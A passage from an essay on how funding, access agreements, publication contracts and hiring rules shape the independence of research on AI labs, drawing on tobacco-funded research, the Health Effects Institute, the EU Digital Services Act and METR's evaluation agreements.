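Two pooled funds in health research show that pooling money can protect researchers' choice of topics or fail to. Tobacco companies funded the first, the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to Bero, none of its peer-reviewed projects focused on secondhand smoke. They studied topics such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air. The centre did fund work on secondhand smoke, but outside peer review, and that work appeared in court cases. Expert review of each proposal did not protect the choice of topics, because reviewers can only compare the proposals they receive.

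The Health Effects Institute in Boston has a better record than the tobacco centre. Since 1980, it has received roughly half its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry. Industry groups had challenged two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early death, and in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that confirmed the link. The agency had an interest in questions that carmakers might have preferred to avoid, and the tobacco centre had no such funder. Two cases can't prove that this explains the institute's better record, but they give some reason to ask who else pays into a fund and who writes its call for proposals, as well as who scores the applications.

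Grantmakers can also keep individual staff away from decisions about people they know. *Request for Feedback*, a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, requires a fund member to withdraw from a decision about a current romantic partner or one from the past year. It requires withdrawal for relatively few other conflicts and otherwise relies on disclosure when the fund recommends a grant. This is practical in a small field, where the people who understand a proposal best often know its author.

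Blind review, which hides applicants' names, would deal with favouritism towards friends and people with impressive mentors. New Zealand's Health Research Council has tried a strong version for its Explorer Grants, in which reviewers judge anonymous proposals only on whether they are workable and could change the field, and the council then draws winners at random from those that qualify. In alignment research, reviewers could often guess who wrote a proposal from the method or software it mentions. Blind review also does nothing about bias against particular topics, since a reviewer who thinks studies of company conduct are a waste of money will reject a proposal for one even if it is anonymous.

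A fellowship could broaden its topics directly by reserving some places for subjects that its usual mentors rarely propose, and having a board without lab employees fill them. MATS already selects some mentors with middling ratings because they add variety, but it doesn't guarantee places for any neglected topic. Suppose 2 per cent of a cohort's projects examine the conduct of AI companies. Reserving a tenth of the places for that subject would raise the share to 11.8 per cent (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118), which in a cohort of 120 is about 14 fellows instead of two or three.

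The obvious drawback is that the reserved places go to mentors who would otherwise have been rejected, some because their projects were weak. MATS struggled to find governance mentors in 2024. The board would also have to decide which topics are neglected, and its members would bring their own preferences. A fellowship could test how serious these problems are at little expense by reserving a tenth of its places for two or three cohorts and comparing the resulting papers with the others. No alignment fellowship appears to have tried this.

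### Guaranteeing access

The legal safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed for good-faith testing suits outsiders who only need a lab not to interfere with their work. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Labs can reasonably object that an attacker caught breaking a model's safeguards would claim to be a researcher. They could address this risk by protecting only people who follow published rules, such as reporting dangerous findings privately first.

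Deeper access requires the company's active help, so a promise not to punish researchers isn't enough. A third party could decide who gets access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators vet researchers and can require very large online platforms to give those researchers data for studying risks to society. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. Lawmakers designed the system for social media and search engines. Regulators have been able to use it only since late 2025, so there is little evidence yet of its effect on research topics.

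A similar system for frontier labs would help our postdoc, because a regulator would decide whether her comparison of chatbots deserved deeper access, instead of Anthropic's staff. Regulators also favour some topics over others, but they wouldn't have a commercial interest in her results.

### Contracts that protect publication

Evaluators can get better terms from labs by pushing for them, as METR's agreements show. Some older agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. The four companies covered in its early 2026 report got only a courtesy draft a week before publication. In the study of Anthropic's research speed later that year, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Its newest agreement with Anthropic narrows what the company can redact.

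Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers of its risk reports can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They must also judge whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company. A company that wanted to redact a damaging fact would therefore have to show it to someone who could tell the public that the redaction was unjustified.

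All these terms apply to professional evaluators. A fellow who writes a paper with a lab employee has no comparable published guarantee, even though she has less bargaining power. Her programme could negotiate one contract for all its fellows. The contract might give the company 30 days to request redactions, limit them to secrets and dangerous details, and let the fellow publish if the company doesn't reply. It should also let her publish the rest of the work under her own name if her mentor's employer objects to the joint version.

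Medicine shows why the contract needs to specify who has the final say. Bero described research on 200 company-funded drug trials with academic lead investigators. Sponsors took part in designing 92 per cent of them, analysing the data in 73 per cent and reporting the findings in 87 per cent. Only a third of the 80 authors who commented said the academic author had the final say. Researchers have also told her that funders later suggest changes to contracts, so a good agreement at the start may not be enough.

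In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a tough investigator from one the company had picked for being friendly. Publication would also spread know-how between labs, whose staff find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. But labs redact evidence that could speed up their competitors, and Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will keep investigations from being fully transparent.

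### What strict rules would cost in knowledge

Rules that limit outsiders' contact with labs also limit what they can learn from lab staff. Anthropic asks its evaluators to be experts in how safety tests can mislead, and many people with that expertise gained it at a lab or from friends there. The standard of independence that accountants follow would exclude many of them. A company that applied it could end up with reviewers who have no obligations to it but miss most of the problems.

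Confidentiality has a similar drawback. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, from public information to material that METR keeps from most of its own staff. The levels cover model access, funding and relationships with labs. Such rules make companies more willing to share secrets, but an evaluator who learns that a popular method fails may be unable to warn colleagues in the same organisation, let alone researchers elsewhere.

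A strict rule would do more damage in hiring than in any other channel of influence. A fellowship could bar its fellows from joining their mentor's company for a year, which would give them less reason to please it. But that rule would have stopped Alwin Peng from taking his work on jailbreaks to Anthropic, which used it to protect Claude, and many good applicants would go elsewhere. A milder rule would give every fellow with a lab mentor a second supervisor from outside the labs, who would spend perhaps an hour a week following the project. The fellow would keep her mentor's advice, and the second supervisor could write her a reference if her results embarrassed the mentor's employer.
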